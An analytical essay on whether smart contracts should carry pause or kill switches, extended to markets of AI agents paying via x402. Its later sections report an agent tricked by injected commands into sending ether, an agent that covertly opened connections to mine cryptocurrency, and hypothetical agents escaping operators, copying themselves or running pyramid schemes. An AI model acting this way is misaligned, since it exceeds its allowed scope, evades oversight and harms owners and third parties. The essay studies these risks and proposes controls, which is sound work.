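A longer notice period would help, but nobody can know in advance how long is enough, because the time needed to exit can vary widely. Ethereum, for example, limits how many validators can leave each day, and in September 2025 the exit queue grew to more than 40 days. With 30 days' notice, stakers who joined the end of that queue would still have been waiting when the change took effect.

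Lido's dual governance protects objectors better than a fixed timelock does, because once they start to leave, it delays decisions until they have withdrawn their ether. But a large enough group can block every upgrade, including useful ones, for weeks or months. That seems acceptable for a service that rarely needs urgent upgrades, provided somebody can still pause a contract under attack.

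## Unstoppable code as a promise, and the option to intervene

Timelocks and exit rights protect users from changes to a contract. A contract that nobody can change or stop wouldn't need them. The founders of Ethereum Classic wanted every contract to be like that, on a "world computer that cannot be shut down". The argument for such contracts has three steps:

1. A promise is worth more if the person who makes it cannot go back on it.
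2. Code that nobody can stop removes the option of going back.
3. A stop switch therefore lowers the value of the promise, even if nobody ever uses it.

### Why people bind themselves

People can gain by giving up options. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) explains this with the sale of a house that is worth 20,000 dollars to a buyer who wants to pay only 16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet of 5,000 dollars with a third party that he will not pay more than 16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over 21,000 in total, so the seller can take 16,000 or lose the sale.

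Promises work in a similar way. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of corporations, because few people would lend money to a company they couldn't sue.

A weakness of the bet is that the seller can pay the third party a small sum to cancel it. Anyone who holds a stop switch for a smart contract is in the same position as that third party.

Kydland and Prescott (1977) argue in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that even well-meaning and well-informed governments do better by following fixed rules than by choosing the best action each time. Patents are one of their examples. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but inventors who expect that policy have less reason to invent. An official who decides after the fact ignores how the expected decision affected people's earlier choices.

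Someone who can freeze the escrow for the dataset has the same problem. Suppose the seller has delivered the work, and there is a 30 percent chance that the buyer paid with stolen money. A freeze might help a theft victim, and it can't discourage this seller from doing the work, which is already finished. But other sellers will expect similar freezes and may turn down jobs.

Elem and Talmon call a related conflict the immutability–intervention paradox. Users often demand intervention in a crisis, but at other times they see the power to intervene as a back door.

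*Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* (Holden and Malani, 2019) applies the idea to business deals. A hold-up happens when one side has spent money that only pays off within the deal, and the other side uses this to demand better terms. In a well-known American case, a salmon company hired fishermen in San Francisco for 50 dollars a season plus two cents per fish. Once the company had taken them to Alaska, they refused to work for less than 100 dollars plus the two cents. The company agreed to the new terms, but two courts disagreed about whether it had to honor them. Courts find it hard to distinguish extortion from a fair response to new circumstances, and the fishermen may have had a real complaint about their nets.

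Holden and Malani suggest a smart contract that automatically fines whoever departs from the agreed procedure. The money goes to random strangers, so the two sides can't quietly return it to each other, and a court can't easily get it back. They recommend locking in the original terms only if the two parties expect hold-ups to cost more than inflexibility would. They disclose that both had consulted for a blockchain startup and that Malani advised a second company.

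Whoever controls a stop switch can use it for a hold-up. Suppose cleaning the dataset costs the seller 60 dollars. After delivery, a corrupt keyholder freezes the 100 dollars and offers to release them in return for half. The seller's best choice is to accept, because 50 dollars is better than nothing, but the seller still loses 10 dollars on the job.

### How much risk will a seller accept?

Let q be the chance that a wrongful freeze leaves the seller with nothing. The seller has to spend the 60 dollars before finding out, so it takes the job only if the expected payment covers its costs:

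(1 − q) × 100 ≥ 60, so q ≤ 40%

At a risk of 10 percent, the seller expects to receive 90 dollars, for an average profit of 30. At 50 percent, it expects to receive only 50 dollars and refuses unless the buyer raises the price to 120.

Sellers with thin margins drop out at a much lower risk. If the work costs 95 dollars, a risk above 5 percent deters the seller. A switch therefore does the most harm in competitive markets, where prices are close to costs.

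A seller may stay away even if no freeze ever happens, so the third step of the argument holds in this example. The size of the effect depends on how likely sellers think a freeze is. If they put the risk at 1 percent, the switch reduces the expected payment by $1, and a seller with costs of $60 will hardly care.

### When a switch is worth having

The calculation changes if a bug could destroy the deposit. Let b be the chance of that, and s the share of such cases in which the switch saves the money and the seller still receives it. The expected payment is then:

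- without a switch: 100 × (1 − b)
- with a switch: 100 × (1 − b + b × s − q)

The switch helps the seller if b × s is greater than q, that is, if it saves more payments than it wrongly stops. The table assumes that the switch saves half of the endangered deposits and wrongly blocks 2 percent of payments.

| Chance that a bug destroys the deposit | Expected payment without a switch | Expected payment with a switch |
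|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 dollars | 97.50 dollars |
| 10% | 90 dollars | 93 dollars |
| 50% | 50 dollars | 73 dollars |

The switch is worth having once the risk of a bug exceeds 4 percent. In the last row, it makes the trade possible, because without it the seller would expect 50 dollars and refuse to work. The third step therefore does not always hold. People who rely on a contract want the money to arrive, and a switch can make that more likely.

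Assuming that keyholders would save half of the deposits is probably optimistic, since those in Elem and Talmon's study saved 38 percent on average. At that rate, a 10 percent risk of a bug justifies a switch only if wrongful freezes stop less than 3.8 percent of payments.

The buyer and seller may also want different switches. If a wrongful freeze lasts past the deadline and ends in a refund, the buyer keeps both the cleaned dataset and the 100 dollars, so a buyer who controlled the switch would have a reason to misuse it.

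### Promises that don't fit new circumstances

The first step of the argument ignores events that nobody foresaw. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study people who save money but expect to be tempted to spend it. Locking the money away would protect them from temptation, but they also expect to learn things later that could give them a good reason to spend. The best solution in their model always includes a minimum level of savings, which rules out the worst choices and still leaves some freedom.

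A contract can have a similar minimum. Compound's pause guardian can never block withdrawals, which are the part of the promise of unstoppable code that matters most to depositors.

Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* corrects two of the original paper's results and shows that the best arrangement can include "money-burning", in which people have to destroy some of their own money in certain situations. A smart contract could apply this by making guardians lose a deposit each time they pause it. They would accept the loss in a real emergency but not for a trivial reason. MakerDAO's shutdown module had a fee of this kind.

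Rigid code also handles honest mistakes badly. Holden and Malani give the example of Apple accidentally emailing a supplier the draft of a final offer. The contract would have to treat the draft as binding, because otherwise Apple could escape any offer by calling it a mistake.

Supporters of unstoppable code can reply that, as the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains, a fixed rule can set out different responses to different circumstances in advance. For example, the escrow could automatically extend its deadline by the length of any USDC pause, so that the honest seller wouldn't lose the fee to a refund.

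The reply works only for events that somebody thought of and that code can detect. Halac and Yared, who study government budgets, note that fiscal rules can't cover every possible shock and that some discretion may therefore be best.

How much flexibility a contract needs depends on how long it has to last. An escrow contract created for a single one-hour job leaves little time for anything unexpected to happen. A pool that holds deposits for years is much more exposed to unexpected events, as the owners of Balancer's version 5 pools learned.

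### Can any code be unstoppable?

Other people can often stop a contract that has no off switch of its own. The escrow pays in USDC, so Circle can block the payment regardless of the escrow's code. Ethereum's users could even adopt new rules that move the money, as they did after the theft from The DAO.

Blocking a future payment can take much less than a majority of a network's computing power or tokens. On Sui, validators with slightly more than a third of the stake can do it. Holden and Malani are therefore too confident when they say that nobody can undo a booked payment without such a majority.

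The defense of unstoppable code is that intervention is much harder in practice when many people have to agree to it. Schelling points out that a buyer who bets with many people instead of one makes it much more expensive for the seller to get the bets cancelled. A fork similarly needs the agreement of thousands of people. A corrupt buyer might bribe one keyholder to block a payment of 100 dollars, but could never persuade a whole network to change its rules to block that payment.

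This defense is convincing for small payments. For very large ones, people have repeatedly coordinated to intervene, so the same code is a stronger promise for 100 dollars than for 100 million. The promise is also limited by its weakest part. If the risk of a wrongful freeze is 1 percent from the stablecoin issuer and 0.1 percent from the escrow's guardians, removing the guardians' switch only lowers the total from about 1.1 to 1 percent, which is a poor tradeoff if the switch also protects against bugs.

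### The same code can enforce threats

A person who can make a binding promise can usually make a binding threat too. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models this with a game tree, a diagram in which each branch is a possible move. A player who deploys a contract cuts off some of their own branches before the game continues. It can be rational to cut off the sensible responses and leave only one that hurts both sides, because the other player will then give in to avoid it.

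Suppose the cleaned dataset is worth 130 dollars to the buyer. Any price between 60 and 130 dollars leaves both sides better off. The buyer deploys a contract that destroys 70 dollars of the buyer's money if it pays this seller more than 61. A price of 62 would now cost the buyer 132 in total, more than the dataset is worth, so the seller can accept a profit of one dollar or walk away.

The seller could do the same by committing first to a minimum price of 129. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach show that being able to go first is never a disadvantage, since a player can always deploy an empty contract. If both commit at the same time, there is no deal, and they lose the 70 dollars they could have shared.

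Working out what to do can also be very hard when many contracts depend on each other. With two contracts and full information, a computer can find the solution in time proportional to the size of the game tree multiplied by its number of endpoints. The problem is PSPACE-hard when the number of contracts is unlimited, so solving it is probably infeasible for large games.

On the other hand, the same tools help people cooperate. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) studies contracts that make one player's action depend on what the others do, and shows that these contracts can stabilize efficient results that would otherwise be unstable. In an invented example, two firms can each pay 60 dollars toward a shared database, and each payment is worth 50 dollars to each firm. A firm that pays alone loses 10 dollars, so neither pays. If each deploys a contract that pays only if the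 other firm does, both pay and each gains 40 dollars.

Schelling's account suggests that a switch that cancels a contract only when both sides sign would weaken threats but leave most promises intact. A threat works only if the victim can't release the person who made it, because once it has failed, both sides would rather cancel it than carry it out. The person who receives a promise, however, usually wants it kept. With such a switch, the seller can refuse to cancel the 100-dollar payment, but the buyer's threat to destroy 70 dollars is no longer frightening, because the seller expects the buyer to agree to cancel it.

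A buyer who wants to threaten people can leave this switch out. The switch also wouldn't have helped the salmon company, which agreed to the new terms only because it had no good alternative.

Some contracts hurt people who never agreed to them. Marino and Juels imagine an AI agent that tries to increase its holdings by launching a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The contract might run exactly as coded and still defraud its later investors. The commitment argument is about the two sides of a deal, so it is no reason to prevent outsiders from intervening in a contract like this one.

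### Do rescues make people careless?

Kydland and Prescott also give the example of houses on a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built there. If people knew the government would not protect them, they would stay away. But they expect the government to build dams once enough houses are standing, so they build and the government has to pay.

Users and developers might behave the same way if they expect validators to return stolen money. Suppose an audit costs 100,000 dollars and reduces the risk of a 10-million-dollar theft from 3 to 1 percent. The audit is worth buying because it prevents an expected loss of 200,000 dollars. But if everyone expects a chain halt to recover 8 million of the 10 million, the audit saves the application's users only 40,000 dollars, so they have no reason to pay for it.

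Skipping the audit would be fine if the rescue cost nothing. But if the halt costs the chain's other users 5 million dollars, the audit also saves them an expected 100,000 dollars. Its total benefit is then 140,000 dollars, more than it costs, but most of that goes to people who have no say in whether to buy it.

This is a real objection to rescues, but the effect is probably weak for most applications. Most thefts in Elem and Talmon's data led to no intervention, so a small project can't count on a rescue. Large projects may have more reason to expect one.

 

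Ruling out rescues also doesn't guarantee that people take care. Parity changed the code of its wallets without an outside audit, and its users never got their ether back. A network that rescues people can limit help to those who took precautions. Kydland and Prescott's flood problem disappears if the law forbids building on the flood plain. Validators could similarly announce that they will halt the chain only for applications with a recent audit, though they might find it hard to refuse to help an unaudited application after a large theft. Victims could also bear part of the loss, as people do with most insurance.

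### Control as a legal liability

Developers have a legal reason to give up control as well. Buterin (2019), in *Control as Liability*, argues that power over users' data and money used to be an asset for companies and is becoming a liability. He cites guidance from FinCEN, the US agency that enforces rules against money laundering. A company that holds customers' coins must follow those rules, while one that only provides software for people to hold their own coins does not. A provider that holds just a second key to a customer's wallet can also be exempt, unless it has total independent control of the money.

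By the same logic, the powers a switch gives its holder matter. An administrator who can replace the escrow's code can send the deposits anywhere. A guardian who can only pause the escrow is more like the holder of a second key, and probably has less legal exposure. Buterin admits that giving up control isn't realistic for everyone, because some services would become too inconvenient or lose their business model.

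If nobody has control, victims may have nobody to sue. National Magazine's *Liability with no control*, a reply to Buterin, argues that the law would then need new principles for deciding who is responsible. Network Law Review's *Control = liability* adds that the concept of control changes over time, so developers can't be sure that a design that avoids liability today will still avoid it later.

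In 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, the mixing service, which North Korean hackers had used to launder money. Six users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the Treasury could not sanction the service's unchangeable contracts, which had no controller. The law lets the government block foreigners' property, and the judges held that these contracts were not property because nobody could own them or keep others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

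The ruling interpreted only one sanctions law, which Congress can change, so it doesn't make unstoppable code legal for every purpose. It still gives developers a reason not to build in a way to intervene, because a contract that somebody can pause or alter looks much more like property.

European law rules out unstoppable code for some smart contracts. Article 36 of the EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, covers smart contracts that carry out agreements to share data. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal*, these contracts need access controls, archives of their transactions and code, and a way to terminate or interrupt them safely. The duties fall on vendors of applications that use such contracts and on people who deploy them for others. Article 36 might cover an escrow that releases a dataset in return for payment, but it probably doesn't cover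 a contract that only pays for cleaning a dataset.

The article may be repealed. McDermott Will & Schulte's *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms* (2025) reports that the European Commission published its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, on November 19, 2025. The package would delete the smart-contract requirements. Frankfurt School's *Positions on individual provisions* (2026) supports the deletion and calls the article impracticable. In July 2026, EU governments were still negotiating their version of the package, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*. The requirements stay in force unless a final law removes them.

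### Switches with limits

Developers can keep a switch but limit its use. Kydland and Prescott themselves suggested that new economic rules should take effect only after two years, and that changing the rules should be slow "in all but emergency situations".

Limits help by reducing what a wrongful freeze costs the seller. The 40 percent threshold applies when the seller loses the whole 100 dollars. If a wrongful freeze costs only 50, the seller accepts a risk of up to 80 percent. If it costs 40 or less, the seller takes the job even when a freeze is certain.

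Here is how four kinds of limits could work in the escrow:

| Limit | Rule | What users can still rely on | What they give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Guardians can stop new jobs but not payments for existing ones | Payment for work already under way | Protection if a thief attacks existing deposits |
| Expiring | Guardians can pause each job once, for up to 48 hours, and its deadline moves back by the same time | Payment at most 48 hours late | Protection if a repair takes longer |
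| Delayed | New code takes effect after 30 days | The original terms for any job that ends sooner | Fast repairs |
| Exit-protected | Buyers can withdraw before a seller starts work | Control of their money until then | Certainty for sellers that a posted job will stay open |

A pause that expires keeps most of the promise of unstoppable code. Suppose a two-day delay costs the seller 2 dollars, and the time limit reduces the share of endangered deposits that the switch saves from 50 to 40 percent. With a 10 percent risk of a bug and a 2 percent risk of a wrongful pause, the seller expects about 94 dollars, compared with 93 with an unlimited switch and 90 with no switch.

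Exit rights are less useful here than in a lending pool. A depositor who withdraws from a pool gets their own money back, but a seller who has delivered a dataset has nothing to withdraw. Letting the buyer leave at that point would break the promise to the seller.

The two sides can also reduce the risk without changing the switch. Schelling suggests dividing a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side has to trust the other with much at once. If the seller cleans the dataset in ten parts and collects 10 dollars after each, a wrongful freeze costs it at most the 6 dollars it spent on the current part. This means ten sets of fees, and it only works for jobs that can be split up.

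## What carries over to markets of AI agents

Software can already buy in steps much smaller than a tenth of a job. With x402, a payment standard that Coinbase introduced in May 2025, an agent pays each time it requests something, such as a page of data or an answer from another AI model. It works like this:

1. The buyer's software asks a server for something.
2. The server replies with a price and the code 402, which means "Payment Required". The web has had this code for decades, but hardly anyone used it.
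3. The buyer's software signs a transfer of that amount, usually in USDC, and repeats the request.
4. A third party, called a facilitator, checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the fee.

Allen and colleagues explain that earlier attempts at small payments on the web failed because people found it tiring to decide whether each page was worth a few cents. An agent can decide much faster, within a policy its owner sets once.

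### How much do agents spend?

Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. Grigera Naón reports that over 87 percent were for less than 10 cents. New wallets made their first payment a median of 18 minutes after receiving money, down from 73 days in late 2025.

Many of these payments probably didn't come from AI agents, because any script can use x402 and leave the same record as an agent would. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge 2026), a report by the analytics firm TRM Labs, examined about 52.7 million dollars in x402 payments on three blockchains. It excluded addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. Of the remaining 25.62 million dollars, 0.6 to 7.5 percent looked like the work of agents, or about 150,000 to 1.9 million dollars since May 2025.

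Even the higher figure may be too low, because Hodge's tests identify agents by payments that vary in size. An agent that always buys the same thing at the same price counts as a script.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth 44.1 million dollars. In 21 percent of them, a wallet paid itself or the money circulated within a closed group. Another 64 percent stayed within a group of linked wallets, which could be fake trade or a company's internal bookkeeping. Only about 188,000 dollars demonstrably reached a service listed in x402's main catalog, though up to 20.3 million may have gone to independent sellers. Faking payments is cheap because the facilitator pays the fees, which totaled about 356,000 dollars for all the payments studied.

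Totals also depend on what people count. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted total of $15 million for x402. Bitquery counted $2.6 billion in payments of this type in August 2026 alone, but almost nine tenths of that went through one bridging contract. Agents on Base and Polygon moved about $57,000 that month.

None of the interventions in the earlier sections responded to agents trading with each other, so any lesson for such markets is an extrapolation. Even by Hodge's higher estimate, agents using x402 have spent less in total than the thief took in Initia's first hack. However, x402 figures cover only purchases, and some agents hold much more money than they spend through x402.

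### Mistakes and thefts by agents

One of Marino and Juels's examples of what can go wrong is an agent named Lobstar Wilde, which tried to tip someone 100 dollars but sent tokens worth 450,000 dollars. That is about three times Hodge's lower estimate for all agents' x402 spending. Another agent, AIxbt, sent ether worth 100,000 dollars to an attacker who had injected commands into it. Researchers at Alibaba found that one of their agents had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to.

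Marino and Juels argue that agents with access to blockchains create three new kinds of harm:

- Autonomy. Nobody may be able to stop or reverse what an agent does. A fraudulent contract can keep taking people's money after the agent that wrote it has shut down.
- Anonymity. The ledger shows addresses and not names, so investigators may be unable to find the agent, or even to tell that an agent was involved.
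- Automaticity. A contract guarantees payment, so an agent can hire people who don't trust it or don't know what it is.

Marino and Juels also list objections to their view. One is that blockchains are easier to stop than their argument assumes, because exchanges can identify customers, issuers can freeze stablecoins and communities have occasionally reversed transactions. Another is that the risks of AI may be overblown. A third is that these risks may be familiar blockchain crimes, committed by AI agents instead of people. Marino and Juels reply to the third that agents can operate at a larger scale than people, and may err or pursue goals their developers never intended.

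The incidents support only part of the argument. Lobstar Wilde and AIxbt made payments that nobody could reverse, but neither case involved an agent that its owner couldn't find or switch off. People have also sent crypto to the wrong address for years. The main difference in these cases is that no person looked at the amount before the agent sent it.

Marino and Juels propose a kill switch for contracts that agents create. This would help with an agent that launches a pyramid scheme, but only if the contract includes the switch. An agent trying to defraud people has no reason to add one, but the companies that make agents' toolkits could add it by default. If such a company kept one key for 10,000 contracts, anyone who stole the key could stop them all. Giving each agent's owner a separate key would avoid this.

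A kill switch wouldn't have saved Lobstar Wilde's tokens or AIxbt's ether, because each loss was a transfer out of the agent's own wallet. Limits on the wallet would have worked better. Marino and Juels suggest spending limits and multisigs that need a human signature. With a limit of 1,000 dollars a day, Lobstar Wilde could have lost at most 1,000 dollars on the first day, and its owner would have had a day to notice before it could lose more. Amazon's cloud business now offers budget and time limits for agents' payments, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps as Study Finds Base Payments Cannot Verify* (2026).

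### Agents that nobody can shut down

A wallet lets an agent pay without asking a person each time. Companies that sell wallets for agents often say that this makes the agent autonomous. Allen and colleagues disagree, because whoever runs the agent's servers can still turn them off.

They are more worried about what they call unstoppable autonomous agents. Somebody could build such an agent deliberately, or an agent could escape its operator and copy itself to other computers. In tests they cite, models have copied themselves on the machine they were running on. Another study found that models could do many of the steps needed to spread to outside computers but not all of them, partly because cloud companies check customers' identities.

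This kind of escape is still conjecture, although Allen and colleagues note that the length of tasks agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019. People may deliberately help agents escape sooner, by doing the steps that the agents can't. Marino and Juels describe a project that already lets developers run agents on a decentralized network.

Emergency powers on a blockchain could weaken such an agent but not switch it off. The agent would have to pay for computers, and Circle could freeze its USDC but not its ether. Cloud companies' identity checks might therefore be a better control than any on the blockchain.

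### Circuit breakers for a whole market

*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), argues that stopping individual agents may not be enough. The researchers think human-level AI could first appear as a network of specialized agents, none of which has all the necessary skills. They propose four layers of defense: market design, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and regulation.

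Their design would separate the market from the open internet and the real financial system, and people would check agents' payments, code and messages before these affected anything outside. Today's agents, by contrast, can use x402 to spend real dollars on the open web.

Having people check every payment would also cost too much. If a reviewer earns 30 dollars an hour and spends 30 seconds on each payment, a check costs 25 cents, more than twice the value of most x402 payments. People can realistically check only unusual payments, so software has to pick those out.

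A circuit breaker with several tiers could do this. Here is an invented example for a market of 10,000 agents that each spend about a dollar an hour:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| One agent spends 20 dollars in an hour | Its wallet stops until its owner approves |
| 500 agents do so within the same hour | The market takes no new jobs but pays for existing ones |
| Failed payments keep rising for another ten minutes | All trading stops for one hour |

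A small problem would stop only one agent, while a fault that spread to many agents would stop the market. But an attacker with 500 wallets could trip the second tier and halt the market by passing the same money between them. Ling and colleagues found that a large share of x402 payments already circulate this way. The breaker would have to ignore payments between wallets with the same owner, which is difficult when the ledger doesn't show who owns them.

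### Can people still respond in time?

In Elem and Talmon's study, keyholders took a median of about 30 minutes to contain an attack. AI makes little difference to attacks that fit into one transaction, because people were already too slow to stop them. It matters more that AI makes flaws cheaper to find.

In February 2026, OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec released EVMBench, which tests agents on 120 flaws from past audits. They reported that agents succeeded in 72.2 percent of the exploit tasks. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) warns that most of the audits were old enough for the models to have seen them in training. It therefore added 22 real incidents from after mid-February 2026, and it also found that agents' results on detecting flaws were unstable.

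*CyberChainBench* (2026) tested models on 541 cases based on real attacks. On the hard cases, the top models scored above 25 percent at exploiting flaws, but the best score for repairing them was 11.1 percent. The agents spent most of their time working out the flaw. Once they understood it, often after a small test, they took as much as they could within a few steps. Most models scored between 31 and 38 percent at detecting flaws, which cost $0.05 to $1.77 per case. Newer models are probably better at all three tasks.

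An attacker could have an agent look for flaws in 1,000 contracts for 1,770 dollars, or 1.77 dollars per contract. At that price, it is worth checking even a contract that holds a few thousand dollars, which used to be hardly worth an expert's time. Agents that deploy their own contracts could create many of these small targets, and validators won't halt a chain to rescue one of them.

It isn't clear whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Allen and colleagues point out that models were better at repairing flaws than exploiting them on an older benchmark, BountyBench, but better at exploiting them on EVMBench. Defenders can also pause a contract first and repair it later. A small contract with no staff would need an automatic pause, which would bring false alarms.

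### Pausing a contract doesn't stop the agent

If guardians pause an escrow contract, an agent can still take any money it holds outside the contract to another contract or chain. A person can do that too, but may need a day to learn how a new application works, while an agent could switch in minutes. A pause still protects the money in the contract, which is usually its purpose, but it does little to stop an agent that is causing the problem.

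In other ways, today's agents are easier to stop than earlier users of blockchains. Hodge found that 99.6 percent of the x402 money he examined was in USDC, so Circle could freeze almost all of it. Ling and colleagues found that one facilitator dominates on each of the two chains they studied. If Base's main facilitator shut down, many agents would be unable to pay until they switched to another. Stopping most agent payments today would require the cooperation of only a few companies. That is useful in an emergency, but it also means that an attacker or an overcautious government would have to target only those few companies.

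### Finding the right agent to freeze

Freezing an account requires evidence about whose money it holds, and agents make that evidence harder to get. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that on the ledger, an x402 payment looks the same as any other USDC transfer that uses the same kind of signed authorization. Hodge adds that agents' owners can register their addresses, but most participants don't. An agent can also create a new wallet and start spending within minutes, so a blocklist may always be out of date.

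Tracing funds to their source doesn't show whether a group of agents serves real customers or belongs to one fraudster. A company that runs agents for thousands of customers may fund them all from one account, and a fraudster with thousands of fake customers would do the same. Ling and colleagues say the two look identical on the ledger. Freezing the company's account to stop one bad agent would cut off every other customer.

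An agent that sends money to a thief may itself be a victim. Freezing AIxbt's wallet after the attack would have protected whatever its owners had left in it, but investigators would have had to find the attacker to recover the stolen ether. Whoever orders a freeze therefore has to work out whether the agent stole, was tricked or made a mistake, although the transfers may be similar in all three cases.

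### Who decides when agents hold the votes?

Token votes are already weighted by tokens held, regardless of who is behind an address, so an owner who divides tokens among 100 agents gets no more votes. But agents, instead of people, would decide how to vote.

Attackers have often relied on few people reading proposals, and some proposals have passed because almost nobody voted. An agent could fix this weakness by reading every proposal, checking what its code does and voting before the deadline. In the Neutron attack, an agent might have noticed that a proposal about an "AI Agent Takeover" would replace the administrators of two applications.

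But agents built on the same model may make the same mistake. Allen and colleagues note that different models tend to fail in similar ways, and prompts that get around one model's safeguards often work on others. If agents using one model cast 60 percent of the votes, a proposal that fooled the model would pass even if everyone else voted against it. An attacker could also hide commands for the agents in the proposal's text. This risk is speculative, but AIxbt's loss shows that injected commands can work on an agent with money.

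Consent to pauses is also less direct when an agent chooses the contracts. People who deposit money in a contract can find out who can pause it. An agent may choose a new contract every hour, and its owner may never learn that a stranger could have frozen the payment. Owners could set a standing rule, such as allowing the agent to use only contracts whose pauses end within 48 hours.

### Leaving before everyone else

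Agents that watch for upgrades around the clock could use an exit window much better than most people can. Arbitrum's users have ten days to notice an ordinary upgrade, and an agent would need only minutes, though it couldn't shorten the withdrawal itself.

Fast agents could hurt people who use the same pool. The pool in the earlier example pays out at most 10 million dollars a day. If agents hold 30 million dollars in it and ask to withdraw within a minute of hearing a rumor, they use up the first three days' allowance, and everyone else waits until the fourth day. A false rumor has the same effect, and agents that use the same model may all believe it.

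In a mass exit, high fees could trap agents with little money, as well as people with small balances. In Ling and colleagues' data, the average paying wallet spent about 90 dollars in nine months, but most spent far less because a few wallets did nearly all the spending.

Nobody has yet seen a mass exit by agents. We know from the 18-minute median that developers start using new wallets quickly, but we can't infer from it what agents would do in a panic.

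### The 100-dollar escrow in an emergency

Suppose the selling agent has delivered the cleaned dataset and spent 60 dollars on the work. The evaluator is about to release the 100 dollars, and the deadline is an hour away. The table shows what would happen in four emergencies. In the last one, the evaluator has released the money just before it.

| Intervention | Buying agent | Selling agent | Owners |
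|---|---|---|---|
| Guardians pause the escrow for two hours | Has the dataset and may also get a refund | Gets paid only if the release comes before the refund | The seller's owner may lose the 60 dollars |
| Circle blocks the selling agent's address by mistake | Gets a refund after the deadline and keeps the dataset | Gets nothing and can't spend the USDC it already had | The seller's owner has to persuade Circle to lift the block |
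| Base halts for 12 hours | Can't use its money on Base | Can't use its money on Base, and the deadline passes | Both need money elsewhere to keep their agents working |
| A fork rolls Base back by an hour | Has the dataset, and the 100 dollars are back in escrow | Loses a payment it may already have spent elsewhere | Both have to find out which payments still exist |

The seller does worse in every row because it delivers first. The same would be true of two people, but they would probably talk to each other, and the buyer might agree to pay later or send the money another way. Agents can do this only if their owners have allowed for it, and a buying agent instructed to spend as little as possible might collect the refund instead.

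Agents could also make an emergency worse by continuing to operate. If the payment fails during a pause, a badly designed buying agent might conclude that the job failed and hire a second seller, which would cost its owner another 100 dollars. After a rollback, the payment would still be in the agent's log but no longer in the ledger. An agent that trusted its log would then refuse to pay an honest seller. If the fork split the chain, the agent would also need to know which of the two ledgers to follow. These are predictions based on how the contracts work, since no such case has been recorded.

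Owners can prevent most of this with simple rules. An agent should check the ledger before it pays or hires anyone, and stop and ask its owner if the newest block is more than a few minutes old. A selling agent should accept only escrows that extend their deadlines after a pause or halt. These rules are hardly worth the effort for x402 payments of less than 10 cents, because a buyer can lose only one payment at a time. An interruption could still cause significant losses if other work depends on the service.

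A wrongful freeze is harder to prepare for, because an agent can't sign a statement in court or prove its identity to Circle. Somebody has to do that for it. Allen and colleagues ask who counts as the operator when an agent funds and runs services by itself, and current rules don't give a clear answer. If the selling agent's owner is anonymous or has lost track of it, there may be nobody to request the return of the money.
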